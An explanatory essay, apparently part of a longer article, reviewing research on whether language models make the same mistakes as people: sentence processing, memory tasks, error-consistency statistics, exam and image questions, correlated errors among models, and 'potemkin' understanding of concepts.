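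People therefore seem to do something beyond prediction at "remained", perhaps going back to reinterpret the sentence. If so, prediction alone can't explain why people have difficulty there, and a model could predict words exactly as people do without showing the same difficulty.

Some similarities appear after the sentence ends. People often still believe that the man hunted the deer, and the discarded reading affects what they write next. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) describes an experiment in which people completed fragments such as "While the nurse washed". They gave the verb an object 33.6% of the time after a garden-path sentence, compared with 29.1% after the version with a comma. Ding found a similar effect in 24 language models, about three quarters as strong as the effect of a sentence in which the deer really was the object.

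Ding also found the cause in the models. A left-to-right transformer computes its representation of "the deer" before it reaches "ran" and can't revise it afterwards, so later words still draw on the old one. When Ding replaced this representation in two of the larger models, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Psychologists have proposed that people hold on to both readings, or that they settle for an interpretation that seems good enough. Neither proposal requires a representation that can't change, so people and models may make the same error for different reasons.

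### Neither too weak nor too strong

*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* tested understanding directly by asking questions about seven kinds of difficult sentence. Each person saw one sentence, a word at a time at half-second intervals, and had five seconds to answer one question about it. The 31 models received the whole sentence at once. The table gives an example and the accuracy for each kind. GPT-5 ran on its low reasoning setting.

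| Sentence | Question | Counted as right | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | Did the man hunt the deer? | No | 13.3% | 32% |
| The complex houses married soldiers. | Are there complex houses? | No | 18.5% | 45% |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | Can you ignore head injuries? | Yes | 28.0% | 83% |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. | Did the policeman see the lights? | No | 29.7% | 45% |
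| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | Who did the student like? | The teacher | 32.3% | 98% |
| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. | Did the barber climb the mountain? | No | 36.9% | 100% |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. | Did the chef hire someone? | No | 41.7% | 65% |

GPT-5 averaged 46.8% on the four garden-path types and 93.7% on the other three. People's averages were much closer, at 25.8% and 32.4%. The researchers suggest that most of the other sentences strain working memory, where models have the advantage, while a garden-path sentence requires the reader to discard a wrong interpretation. More reasoning raised GPT-5's overall average substantially, to 88.9%, but made some of the smallest models worse.

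In the deer example, as with the stew on the table, the answer key may count a reasonable conclusion as wrong. The sentence doesn't say what the man hunted, and the deer is a sensible guess. The researchers also used a clear version, "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted". Only 19.1% of people gave the answer counted as right for clear sentences of this kind, compared with 13.3% for the garden-path ones, so most of the supposed errors have little to do with the misleading grammar.

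To correct for this, the researchers compared accuracy on each hard sentence with accuracy on its clear version. People did better on the clear version, and models generally did too, but only if they were neither too weak nor too strong for that kind of sentence. Weak models did badly on both versions, and strong ones did well on both. On sentences like the one about the banker and the barber, the two smallest Qwen models were too weak to show the human pattern, the two middle ones showed it, and the two largest were too strong. These models weren't using reasoning. The rule worked well for six of the seven kinds of sentence and had more exceptions for sentences like the one about the deer.

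We would expect something like this from any solver, because one that is always wrong or always right can't do worse on the harder version. The pattern is therefore compatible with the task explanation and doesn't show that models and people make mistakes in the same way. Most of the questions, like the soup prompts, also had only one possible wrong answer.

The order of difficulty is more informative. For larger open models, the order of the seven kinds of sentence tended to be closer to the order for people, and the order for OpenAI's o4-mini had a rank correlation of 0.93 with people's. But there were only seven kinds to rank, and o4-mini was the best match among 31 models.

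### Forgetting digits

Different mistakes are easier to tell apart in lists of digits because a list can be wrong in many ways. In the digit-span task, a person sees and repeats increasingly long series of digits until they fail. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave this and nine other memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. People recalled 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated lists of up to 20 digits perfectly.

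Both people and language models find it harder to repeat digits backwards than forwards, but models' performance drops more. According to *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), people's average span falls from about seven digits to five, while most models drop from over 50 to between 11 and 20. In *CogBattery*, which tested a broader set of 54 models, the models were better than people at repeating nine digits (75% against 33%) but worse at reversing three (61% against 96%).

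Wang and colleagues wanted models that forget as people do, because a simulated student with a perfect memory is of little use for testing lessons. They scored the models by how closely the distribution of their results on a task matched people's, with 1 meaning an exact match. Asking the models to act like a human participant made no difference on digit span. Adding a reminder that people have limited memories raised a few models' scores, including one Qwen model's by 0.55. They also built a version that had to store what it read in four short notes and answer only from those, which raised another Qwen model's score by 0.61.

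The models and people still made different mistakes. Of the wrong answers from models that had been reminded of human memory limits, 87% had the right number of digits, compared with 55% of people's wrong answers. A typical model error was to change a 0 to an 8 in the middle of an eleven-digit list and get everything else right, which people rarely do. The version with four notes tended to stop early, for example giving 3 1 0 3 4 for 3 1 0 3 4 1 3 1, which is also unusual for people.

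A model can match people's digit-recall scores without making the same mistakes, because the score records only the longest list repeated without error. If a person and a model both repeat seven digits correctly but fail at eight, they get the same score even if their wrong answers differ.

Wang and colleagues also measured how often a wrong digit followed another wrong digit. The rate was 71.2% for people, 56.1% for the reminded models and 94.1% for the models with four notes. Skipped digits may account for part of the human rate. Someone who leaves out the 0 in 3 1 0 3 4 1 3 1 answers 3 1 3 4 1 3 1, which is wrong from the third position onwards. The reminded models were imitating forgetfulness with the whole list still in their prompt, so they had no need to lose their place. The rate for the models with four notes is so high because an answer that stops early is wrong at every remaining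 position.

Giving GPT-5.4 examples of people's answers improved its score only when the examples came from the same task. Examples from a word-memory task didn't help with digits, so the model hadn't learned from them how people forget in general.

Some memory tasks produce more human-like errors without any such prompting. In the N-back task, a person sees letters one by one and says whether each matches the letter N places earlier. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) reports that all 15 models tested got worse as N grew, as people do. With N set to 2, the typical model wrongly accepted 79% of decoys, which matched the letter one or three places earlier, but only 4% of other non-matching letters. The models in *CogBattery* also accepted many letters that weren't decoys, so the likeness to human errors depends on the models and the version of the task.

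### Reading the same story twice

Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, tested memory and next-word prediction together. They took five passages from spoken stories and showed each one two to four times in a row. The 100 participants read one word at a time. About every 13 words, the text stopped and they had to guess the next word, with the previous ten words on the screen. GPT-2 Small had to predict the same words, after extra training so that it worked with whole words, as the participants did.

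On the first reading of one passage, people and GPT-2 found the same words hard to predict, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation fell to 0.24 on the second reading and 0.05 on the third. People improved a little each time, while GPT-2 was nearly perfect after one reading.

The researchers traced GPT-2's improvement to attention heads that copy. When such a head reaches "farmhouse", it attends to the word that came after the earlier "farmhouse" in the text. These heads first appeared in layer 6 of the model's 12.

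The researchers then gave the heads in that layer a preference for recent words. Before each head divided up its attention, they added a bonus for a word k places back:

bonus = α × k^(−c)

They chose this shape because human memory fades similarly, and fitted α and c separately for each head. In one of their examples, α is 0.373 and c is about 1, so the bonus multiplies the weight on the previous word by about 1.45 but the weight on a word 64 places back by only 1.006. After the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, the distant word gets a smaller share than before.

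They fitted the bonus to human guesses on one passage and tested it on the other four. The correlation with people rose by about 0.2 on later readings, which restored part of the likeness, and fell by only 0.03 on the first reading. The bonus also made GPT-2 worse at predicting the next word, increasing its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about that word, by more than 40% on other stories. Changing layer 9 instead gave the largest gain in likeness and increased perplexity by only about 15%.

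The result suggests that people's mistakes on the later readings come from forgetting. GPT-2 predicted much as people did when neither had seen the passage before, and it became more like them again when it made less use of distant words. Copying heads may not be the whole explanation, because the bonus helped at least slightly in every layer, including those before the copying heads. The researchers also fitted the bonus to human answers, so some other way of weakening the model's memory might have worked as well.

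Weakening a model's memory doesn't always make it more like people. Several studies that Oh and Linzen cite predicted reading times better by limiting the model's access to earlier words. But when Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction*, gave transformers a memory that fades, the models learned language better and predicted reading times worse. Oh and Linzen think current methods may be too simple, because how much a word fades depends only on its distance or how common it is. People also confuse similar items in memory, such as the rat, the cat and the dog, and a model that did the same might make more of the mistakes people make.

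## Wrong answers on exams and image questions

Exam scores, like digit spans, can match even when the mistakes differ. Two people who both get 80 out of 100 on a multiple-choice exam may have missed different questions, or missed the same questions but chosen different wrong options. A claim that a model performs like people can therefore mean that it gets the same score, misses the same questions, or chooses the same wrong answers. Only the last is a shared error in the strict sense.

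### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure of whether two solvers miss the same questions. They call it error consistency, and it uses a statistic known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two solvers agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. The expected agreement is how often this would happen if their errors were unrelated. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, it is

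p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Suppose both solvers are right 80% of the time. By chance, they would both be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, which gives an expected agreement of 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, then

κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

If two solvers each miss 20 questions on a 100-question test, a kappa of 0.5 means that they miss 12 of the same questions, compared with the 4 expected by chance. Kappa is 1 if they miss exactly the same questions, 0 if they share only as many mistakes as expected by chance, and negative if they share fewer.

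Kappa can also be understood as a share of copied results when two solvers are equally accurate. If the second solver copies the first one's result on some questions and answers the others independently, kappa is the share of questions it copies, which is half in this example. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. Real solvers can have the same kappa without copying anything.

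Geirhos and colleagues consider similar errors necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies. Two solvers that use the same method should find the same questions difficult, so a kappa near zero suggests that their methods differ. A high kappa doesn't show that their methods are the same. For example, Quicksort and Mergesort sort a list in different steps but always produce the same result, so nobody could tell them apart from their output. Hard questions can also produce a high kappa, as the task explanation predicts.

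Even the "necessary" part applies only to systematic errors. If two people added long numbers by the same method but each forgot carries at random, their kappa on equally difficult sums would be close to zero.

When Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen image-recognition networks on altered pictures, such as silhouettes and line drawings, the networks were more consistent with one another than people were. On two of the three kinds of picture, the consistency between networks and people was close to zero. These networks had learned to label photographs, not to predict text, so the result is not direct evidence about language models, but it shows that systems of one kind can share many errors with each other and few with people.

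### Why kappa can be unreliable

Kappa depends heavily on chance when there are few errors. Suppose two solvers each get 98 out of 100 questions right. If they share no mistakes, kappa is −0.02. If they share one, it is 0.49, and if they share both, it is 1. If only one solver makes mistakes, kappa is zero no matter how many there are. If neither makes any, the formula divides by zero.

A difference in accuracy also limits kappa. Suppose a person gets 80% of the questions right and a model gets 95%. Even if the person also misses every question the model misses, they disagree on the 15% that only the person gets wrong. Their observed agreement is 85%, their expected agreement is 77%, and kappa is only 0.35. A strong model can therefore have a low kappa with people even though all its mistakes are ones people make.

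Klein and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 questions and aiming for about 75% accuracy, and never more than 90%. In their simulations, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 questions. They also reanalysed an influential comparison of people with 52 image models. The gap between people and models held up, but many differences between models were too small to be reliable. Current language models get nearly everything right on many tests, so good comparisons with people are harder to find.

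### The wrong options students choose

Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, a limitation that Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. If the correct answer is A, and one solver chooses B while another chooses C, the measure counts them as agreeing because both are wrong. To find out whether models give the same wrong answers as people, researchers have to compare the options each chose.

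*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compares the mistakes of language models and students on 3,202 exam questions in six areas, including mathematics, biology and reading comprehension. At least 50 students answered each four-option question, and they were right 60.5% of the time on average. The models were versions of Llama and Qwen with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

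The researchers measured the probability a model gave to each option in two ways. In the letter method, the prompt contained the question and all four options, and they recorded the model's probability for each of the letters A to D. In the text method, the prompt contained only the question, and they calculated the model's probability for the wording of each option, averaged over the option's tokens so that long answers weren't at a disadvantage. They then left out the correct answer and checked whether the model gave higher probabilities to the wrong options that more students had chosen.

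For the five models in the main comparison, the correlation was 0.28 to 0.37 with the letter method but only 0.13 to 0.18 with the text method. The table shows how often the models' wrong answers matched the students' most popular wrong option. A random choice among the three wrong options would match it a third of the time.

| Model | Wrong answers (letter method) | Chose students' favourite (letter method) | Chose students' favourite (text method) |
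|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 1,887 | 49.2% | 38.7% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 1,781 | 51.6% | 39.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 794 | 56.5% | 41.3% |
| Llama 70B | 747 | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Qwen 72B | 435 | 59.3% | 42.6% |

Model size made little difference. The largest Qwen model has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest and made about a quarter as many mistakes, but when it was wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong answer only 8 percentage points more often. Even this small increase may not mean that larger models' mistakes are more like students' mistakes. The largest model's mistakes were mostly on questions that were hard for it, and these may be questions with one especially tempting wrong option.

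Random choice is a low standard for comparison, and another student would be a better one. Liu and colleagues explain their scoring with an example in which 30%, 20% and 15% of students choose the three wrong options. A student who gets this question wrong has a 30/65, or 46%, chance of choosing the most common wrong answer. If that is typical, models choose the students' most common wrong answer about as often as students do, or slightly more often, which is a closer match than the modest correlations suggest.

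The text method is closer to next-token prediction, the original training task, because it measures how likely an answer is to follow the question as text. If models shared students' errors mainly because those errors are likely text, this method should reveal the match well. Liu and colleagues suggest that the letter method works better because students also compare the options before choosing. The text method is also sensitive to wording unrelated to the question, which may hide some of the match.

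Models could still be copying human mistakes. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) found that models were moderately successful at predicting which wrong answer students would choose most often, but worse at predicting the least popular one. The paper suggests that models may have learned about common errors from teaching material, which would explain the difference if such material seldom discusses rare mistakes. The task explanation is also plausible, because exam writers choose wrong options that will tempt anyone with partial knowledge.

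### A physics test that wasn't online

One way to test for copying is to use an exam that models can't have seen. Earlier researchers noticed that chatbots' wrong answers on well-known physics tests often resembled students' misconceptions, but those tests had been online for years. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026), Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues used 21 new questions about relative motion that nobody had published online. They gave each question 30 times to three models and compared the answers with those of 267 first-year physics students.

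The students got 62% right on average. GPT-5.2, with its reasoning switched off, got 73%, Gemini 3 Pro got 89% and Gemini 3 Flash got 97%.

The models mostly made different mistakes from the students. In nine cases, a model gave the same wrong answer to a question at least 40% of the time, and that answer was never the students' most common wrong answer. One question shows a drone flying straight across a river while Alice passes in a boat, and asks how fast the drone moves from Alice's point of view. The drone moves faster for her than for someone on the bank, because the boat's motion adds a sideways component. About 84% of students got this right, but GPT-5.2 answered all 30 times that it was impossible to tell without knowing the speeds.

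The model made this mistake because it misread the drawing and described the drone as flying partly along the river. The physics it then applied was correct. Most of the models' errors came from misread drawings, so the test is weaker evidence of whether they share students' misconceptions about physics. A fairer test would describe the same new situations in words.

Tufino and colleagues also found that the models' wrong answers were concentrated on one option, while the students' wrong answers were more spread out. As with the likelihood ratings for everyday events, this comparison is a little unfair, because it sets one model's repeated answers against those of many different people.

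### Questions about images

Images are useful for comparing errors because experimenters can control how much people see. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people and 20 models on 960 image questions from ten benchmarks. As with the soup prompts, each question in the main experiment had only one possible wrong answer.

People saw each image either for 80 milliseconds, which is too short for them to move their eyes around it, or for as long as they liked. They read the question either before or after seeing the image. The last column of the table gives the average kappa between one person and the majority of the others.

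| Condition | Time with the image | Question first? | Accuracy | κ among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 ms | no | 66.9% | 0.37 |
| Cued glimpse | 80 ms | yes | 68.7% | 0.39 |
| Free viewing | unlimited | no | 75.8% | 0.51 |
| Guided search | unlimited | yes | 81.0% | 0.63 |

The conditions under which people are tested affect whether a model seems better than them. Thirteen of the 20 models outscored people who had just a glimpse, but only six outscored people in guided search. Kang and colleagues found that about half of 101 reports on image benchmarks gave no human baseline, and only one mentioned a time limit for the people it tested.

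The highest kappa between a model and the majority of people was about 0.4, well below the 0.63 that people reached in guided search. Part of this gap may come from differences in accuracy. Gemini-3.8-Flash got 93.5% right, and kappa between solvers with accuracies of 93.5% and 81% can't exceed 0.46. The limit would be higher for a majority that is more accurate than a single person. But many of the models were no more accurate than people, so accuracy differences can't explain the whole gap.

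### Two kinds of image model

Fourteen of the 20 models were autoregressive. They convert the image into tokens, which a language model processes together with the question to generate an answer. The other six were dual encoders, such as CLIP, which convert the image and each possible text into separate lists of numbers and select the text whose list best matches the image's.

Kang and colleagues compared each model's errors with those of people in each condition. SigLIP, a dual encoder, most closely matched people in the glimpse condition. It disagreed with the majority of them on about 370 of the 960 questions, compared with about 430 expected if its errors were random, for a kappa of roughly 0.13.

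All six dual encoders most resembled people who saw the image only briefly. Among the autoregressive models, eight most resembled people doing guided search, three resembled people viewing freely, and the three least accurate resembled people who saw the image briefly. A dual encoder has to process the image before it can use the question, much like a person who learns only afterwards what to look for. But this order can't fully explain the result, because people in the free-viewing condition also saw the question after the image.

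Accuracy explains part of the difference. Every dual encoder was less accurate (57% to 64%) than every autoregressive model (66% to 94%). To see what accuracy alone would produce, the researchers shuffled each model's correct answers among questions that people found similarly hard. Nine of the 14 autoregressive models resembled guided search more than their shuffled answers did, but five of the six dual encoders resembled a glimpse about as much as theirs did. When the researchers removed questions until a dual encoder and a strong autoregressive model were equally accurate, the autoregressive model still matched guided search in only 6 of 16 pairs.

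Next-token prediction may not be the reason some models' errors are more like those of a person who takes time to look. The models trained on it also differ from the others in their training data, their size and how they prepare images, and only one of the two groups reads the image and the question together. In one comparison, an encoder from the CLIP family matched a glimpse when it worked alone, while LLaVA-1.5-13B, in which a language model reads that same encoder's output, matched guided search. Even these two differ in training and size. A clean test would train two models of the same size and design on the same data and change only the objective.

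The training objective alone is also unlikely to explain which vision models share people's errors. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 vision models on 80 silhouettes of objects. Of the 34 that were more accurate than people, only four were as consistent with people as people were with one another. CLIP nearly reached that level, although it isn't a next-token predictor. SigLIP, which also learned by matching images with text, was more accurate than people but shared few of their errors. With only 80 silhouettes, however, each model's kappa is uncertain.

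### Errors that models share with one another

Different language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did accurate models from different companies.

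Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models with a version of kappa that takes account of which option each model prefers and how strongly. For each question, they multiply the probabilities that two models give to the same option and add up the results. Suppose one model gives three options 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The observed agreement is

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.49

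The researchers averaged this over all questions and corrected for chance as before. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that the errors of more accurate models were more alike.

The cause is still unclear. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so difficulty probably isn't the main reason. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that post-training contributes. It also seemed to hold for a few models with a different network design, called Mamba. As in the soup study, wrong answer keys could also make good solvers look alike, because questions with a wrong key make up a larger share of a model's apparent errors as its real errors disappear.

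### Models as independent witnesses

Developers often have several models vote on an answer, or judge another model's work, in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. Shared errors make this less useful, because agreement between models that make the same mistakes is weaker evidence that they are right, as it is between witnesses who got their story from the same place.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information such a panel provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of effective votes is

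k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here φ was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. If the models had made their errors independently, at the same individual rates, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. People scored between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on this and two similar tasks. That comparison favours people, because the right answer was defined as whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Most people were therefore right on every question, so their errors couldn't coincide as completely as the models' could.

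The pattern also appears in law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote could not identify which one.

Voting among models can be useful. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) selected groups of models for their differences and compared them with equally capable groups. The more varied groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. On WorldSense, wrong answers fell from 4.6 to 3.2 per 100 questions. On the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam, they fell by 4.3 per 100, but mainly because the varied groups more often failed to reach a majority.

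The form of the question also affects how often every model gets it wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found almost no multiple-choice questions that every model missed, but more such questions in open-ended mathematics and programming. GPQA, a set of hard science questions, switched from the first pattern to the second when the researchers removed the answer options. With four options and many models, at least one model is likely to choose the right answer, if only by luck.

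The same caution applies to comparisons between models and people. If most of the 38 models in the fallacy study make a mistake that people make, the cause may be something the models share, such as training on the same web pages. Models may also resemble one another more than they resemble people, as they did on the coloured-grid puzzles.

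## Correct definitions, failed applications

An exam can test a student's understanding with only a few questions if the teacher chooses ones that expose the mistakes students usually make. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that the same exam is a valid test of a language model only if models misunderstand things in the ways people do. Otherwise a model might pass without understanding the subject.

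In the main example from "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models", GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it had to complete an ABAB poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". Asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly said they don't. The paper calls such failures potemkins, after the fake villages that the Russian minister Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

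### How a keystone works

An interpretation of a concept is a rule f that labels every relevant piece of text, such as an example of the concept or a proposed definition, as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f\*, is correct. Let H be the set of all interpretations that people could have, including mistaken ones.

A keystone is a minimal set of texts that shows whether a person has understood. If someone's interpretation belongs to H and agrees with f\* on every text in the keystone, it must be f\*. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with f\* on the whole keystone but disagrees on at least one other text. Each text where it disagrees is a potemkin.

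A haiku, for instance, has three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Suppose the only mistake people make is to think the pattern is 5-8-5. Suppose also that some model makes a stranger mistake, requiring 5-7-5 in poems about nature but accepting any three lines on other subjects.

| Is this a haiku? | Correct reading | Human misreading | Strange misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 5-7-5 poem about a frog | yes | no | yes |
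| A 5-8-5 poem about a frog | no | yes | no |
| A 5-7-5 poem about a tax return | yes | no | yes |
| A 5-8-5 poem about a tax return | no | yes | **yes** |

Any one of these questions is a keystone, because a person with the 5-8-5 misreading gets all four wrong. The model with the strange misreading gets the first three right, so an examiner who used only those three would wrongly conclude that it understood haiku.

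The choice of keystone depends on which mistakes people make. If some people also think that any three-line poem is a haiku, they would answer the first question correctly, so it no longer works on its own, though the second question still does.

### When a human test is valid for a model

Let M be the set of all interpretations that models could have. Mancoridis and colleagues state that keystones are a valid test for models if M = H, meaning that models and people can misread a concept in exactly the same ways.

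This is more than the test needs. It is enough for every model interpretation to be one that a person could have, even if people also make mistakes that no model makes. If a model answers every keystone question correctly, its interpretation is in M and therefore also in H. By the definition of a keystone, the only interpretation in H that gets every question right is f\*, so the model has understood the concept. If no model ever believed in the 5-8-5 pattern, a question designed to catch that belief would be unnecessary for models but harmless.

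A particular test can be valid even if this condition fails. A model that treated 6-7-5 as the haiku pattern might be making a mistake that no person makes, but it would still get the first question in the table wrong. The test's validity depends on whether any model that misunderstands haiku could pass that keystone. The abstract overstates the paper's result by describing human-like misunderstandings as necessary for a valid test.

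The condition also concerns which kinds of misreading are possible, so it doesn't require models and people to miss the same questions, which is the agreement kappa measures. A model could satisfy the condition even if it had a much lower error rate than people and a low kappa with them.

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) makes a related argument using measurement invariance, a requirement from psychology that a test measure the same thing in every group that takes it. Psychologists check, for example, whether a test is biased against people who aren't native speakers. The paper argues that we can't assume invariance even between two language models, because their developers may have tuned them on different material.

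Exam scores are still meaningful. Mancoridis and colleagues point out that a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample from the same exam. But it is risky to conclude that the model can also do the other things a person with that score could do.

### The experiment with 32 concepts

To find out how common potemkins are, the researchers used definitions as keystones, assuming that a person who can clearly define a concept understands it. They tested seven models on 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choices) and 11 psychological biases. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

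Each model defined all 32 concepts, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct. The models then had to use the concepts in three ways. The potemkin rate is based on how often a model misused a concept it had defined correctly.

| Task | What the model had to do | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Say whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
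| Generation | Write an example that meets extra conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | Change a text so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is twice the share of wrong answers because a model that guessed on every yes-or-no question would still get half of them right. The researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 would mean no better than guessing:

potemkin rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

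For classification, this is 2 × (1 − 0.725) = 0.55. A model that answered 45% of the questions correctly and picked between two answers at random for the other 55% would be right 45% + 27.5% = 72.5% of the time.

The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that the doubling makes the results look worse and harder to read. To undo this, it halves all the rates and gets about 20% for generation and editing. But the researchers doubled only the classification rate. In game theory, for example, Gemini 2.0 has a generation rate of 1.00 with a standard error of zero, which makes sense only if it failed every time.

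The results also varied a great deal by subject. On average, the seven models misclassified about 21% of the game theory examples but failed 71% of the generation tasks. For psychological biases, they misclassified about 35% of the examples but failed only 16% of the generation tasks. If the models had failed simply because they didn't understand the concepts, the subject with more classification errors should also have had more generation failures. The difference suggests that much of the difficulty lay in the particular tasks.

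### Would people do better?

No people took these tests, so we can't tell how often people who can define a concept would fail to apply it in the same ways. Mancoridis and colleagues say a person who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes, but their evidence is a set of examples they selected to illustrate the point. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, repeats the claim that no human who could define a concept would fail to apply it in these ways.

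The LessWrong post questions this because students often memorise definitions to pass exams and then can't use them. Its author still guesses that people would do better than the models, failing less than 20% to 30% of the time. The relevant comparison is between people and models that have defined the concept correctly. If 15% of such people failed at generation, most of the models' 40% failure rate would still need a separate explanation. If 40% of them failed, the experiment would give little reason to think that models misunderstand concepts in a way that people don't.

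Some of the tasks would be hard for people who know the definitions. One involved the mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, in which players choose at random and neither can do better by changing their odds. The model had to invent a game in which, for example, Player 1 takes the first action 30% of the time. Someone who had only learned the definition might start by adjusting Player 1's payoffs, but Player 1's odds depend on Player 2's payoffs. Suppose Player 2 chooses between left and right, and gets these payoffs:

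| Player 1's action | Player 2 goes left | Player 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| First (30%) | 8 | 1 |
| Second (70%) | 2 | 5 |

Going left earns Player 2 an average of 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.8, and going right earns 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 5 = 3.8. Player 2 therefore has no reason to prefer either, as the equilibrium requires. Many students who could recite the definition would probably fail to work this out.

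Another condition seems impossible to meet as written. Some prompts about symmetric games could require every number in the payoff table to be different, across both players. But in a symmetric game both players have the same set of possible payoffs, so every number appears at least twice. This problem can have affected at most 7 of the 224 generation tasks, too few to explain the overall rate.

In the literary tasks, the extra conditions had little to do with the concept. A model might have to write an example of a literary technique that was about friendship, used dialogue and included the word "gravity". It could presumably fail by leaving out the dialogue, even if it understood the technique.

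The psychological examples have a different problem. They were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three experts recruited online judged whether each post showed a particular bias, and the majority decided the right answer. In one post, a man worries about why his girlfriend is so secretive with her phone, and the question is whether he is assuming selfish motives in other people. An outvoted expert would count as failing to apply a concept that he or she could certainly define.

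### Are definitions good keystones?

Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a definition alone may not be enough. They mention a student who can state the quadratic formula but has yet to show they can apply it. They therefore simulated larger keystones, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications. A model counted as understanding the concept if it then answered ten more classification questions correctly. Enlarging the keystone helped only modestly.

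This standard is demanding because a solver with independent errors and a 5% error rate has only about a 60% chance of getting all ten right, as with the ten steps of a two-digit multiplication. At the models' average accuracy of 72.5%, the chance is 4%. A model could do much better on some concepts than others, but a model with a low score on this measure can still get most individual questions right.

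It can also be hard to tell whether a definition is correct. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models would notice altered definitions. All the models accepted 69 of the faulty definitions. One was for "conversational". The original definition described a system whose interaction with its user resembles human dialogue, but the altered version left out the user, so it could also have covered two systems communicating. The paper adds that people would probably struggle to spot such omissions too.

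In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a faulty definition that at least one other model had rejected. The paper suggests that the reasoning models had enough information to fill in the missing part and so failed to detect the omission. Human graders may do the same when they read a model's definition, so the 94.2% figure could be slightly too high.

Next-token training gives a further reason to distrust a model's correct definition as evidence of understanding. The web has many similar definitions of a haiku, so a model can learn to produce one as a familiar piece of text. A haiku about friendship that includes dialogue and the word "gravity" is far rarer. The gap between defining and using a concept may therefore resemble the gap between rot-13 and rot-12, where models did better on rot-13, the more common task. If so, a good keystone for a model would be a task that is rare in its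 training text, whereas people can be tested with any question that exposes their usual mistakes.

### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that fails to apply a concept may misunderstand it in a consistent way, like the strange view of haiku in the table, or it may contradict itself. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had models write examples and non-examples of each concept. Then, in a separate conversation, they asked each model whether each text it had written was an example. They tested nine models, adding OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini to the original seven.

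On average, a model's answers contradicted each other in about 11% of cases. The researchers doubled this figure, as before, and reported an incoherence score of 0.22. These contradictions don't fit the theory well, because it assumes that a model has one interpretation and gives each text a fixed answer.

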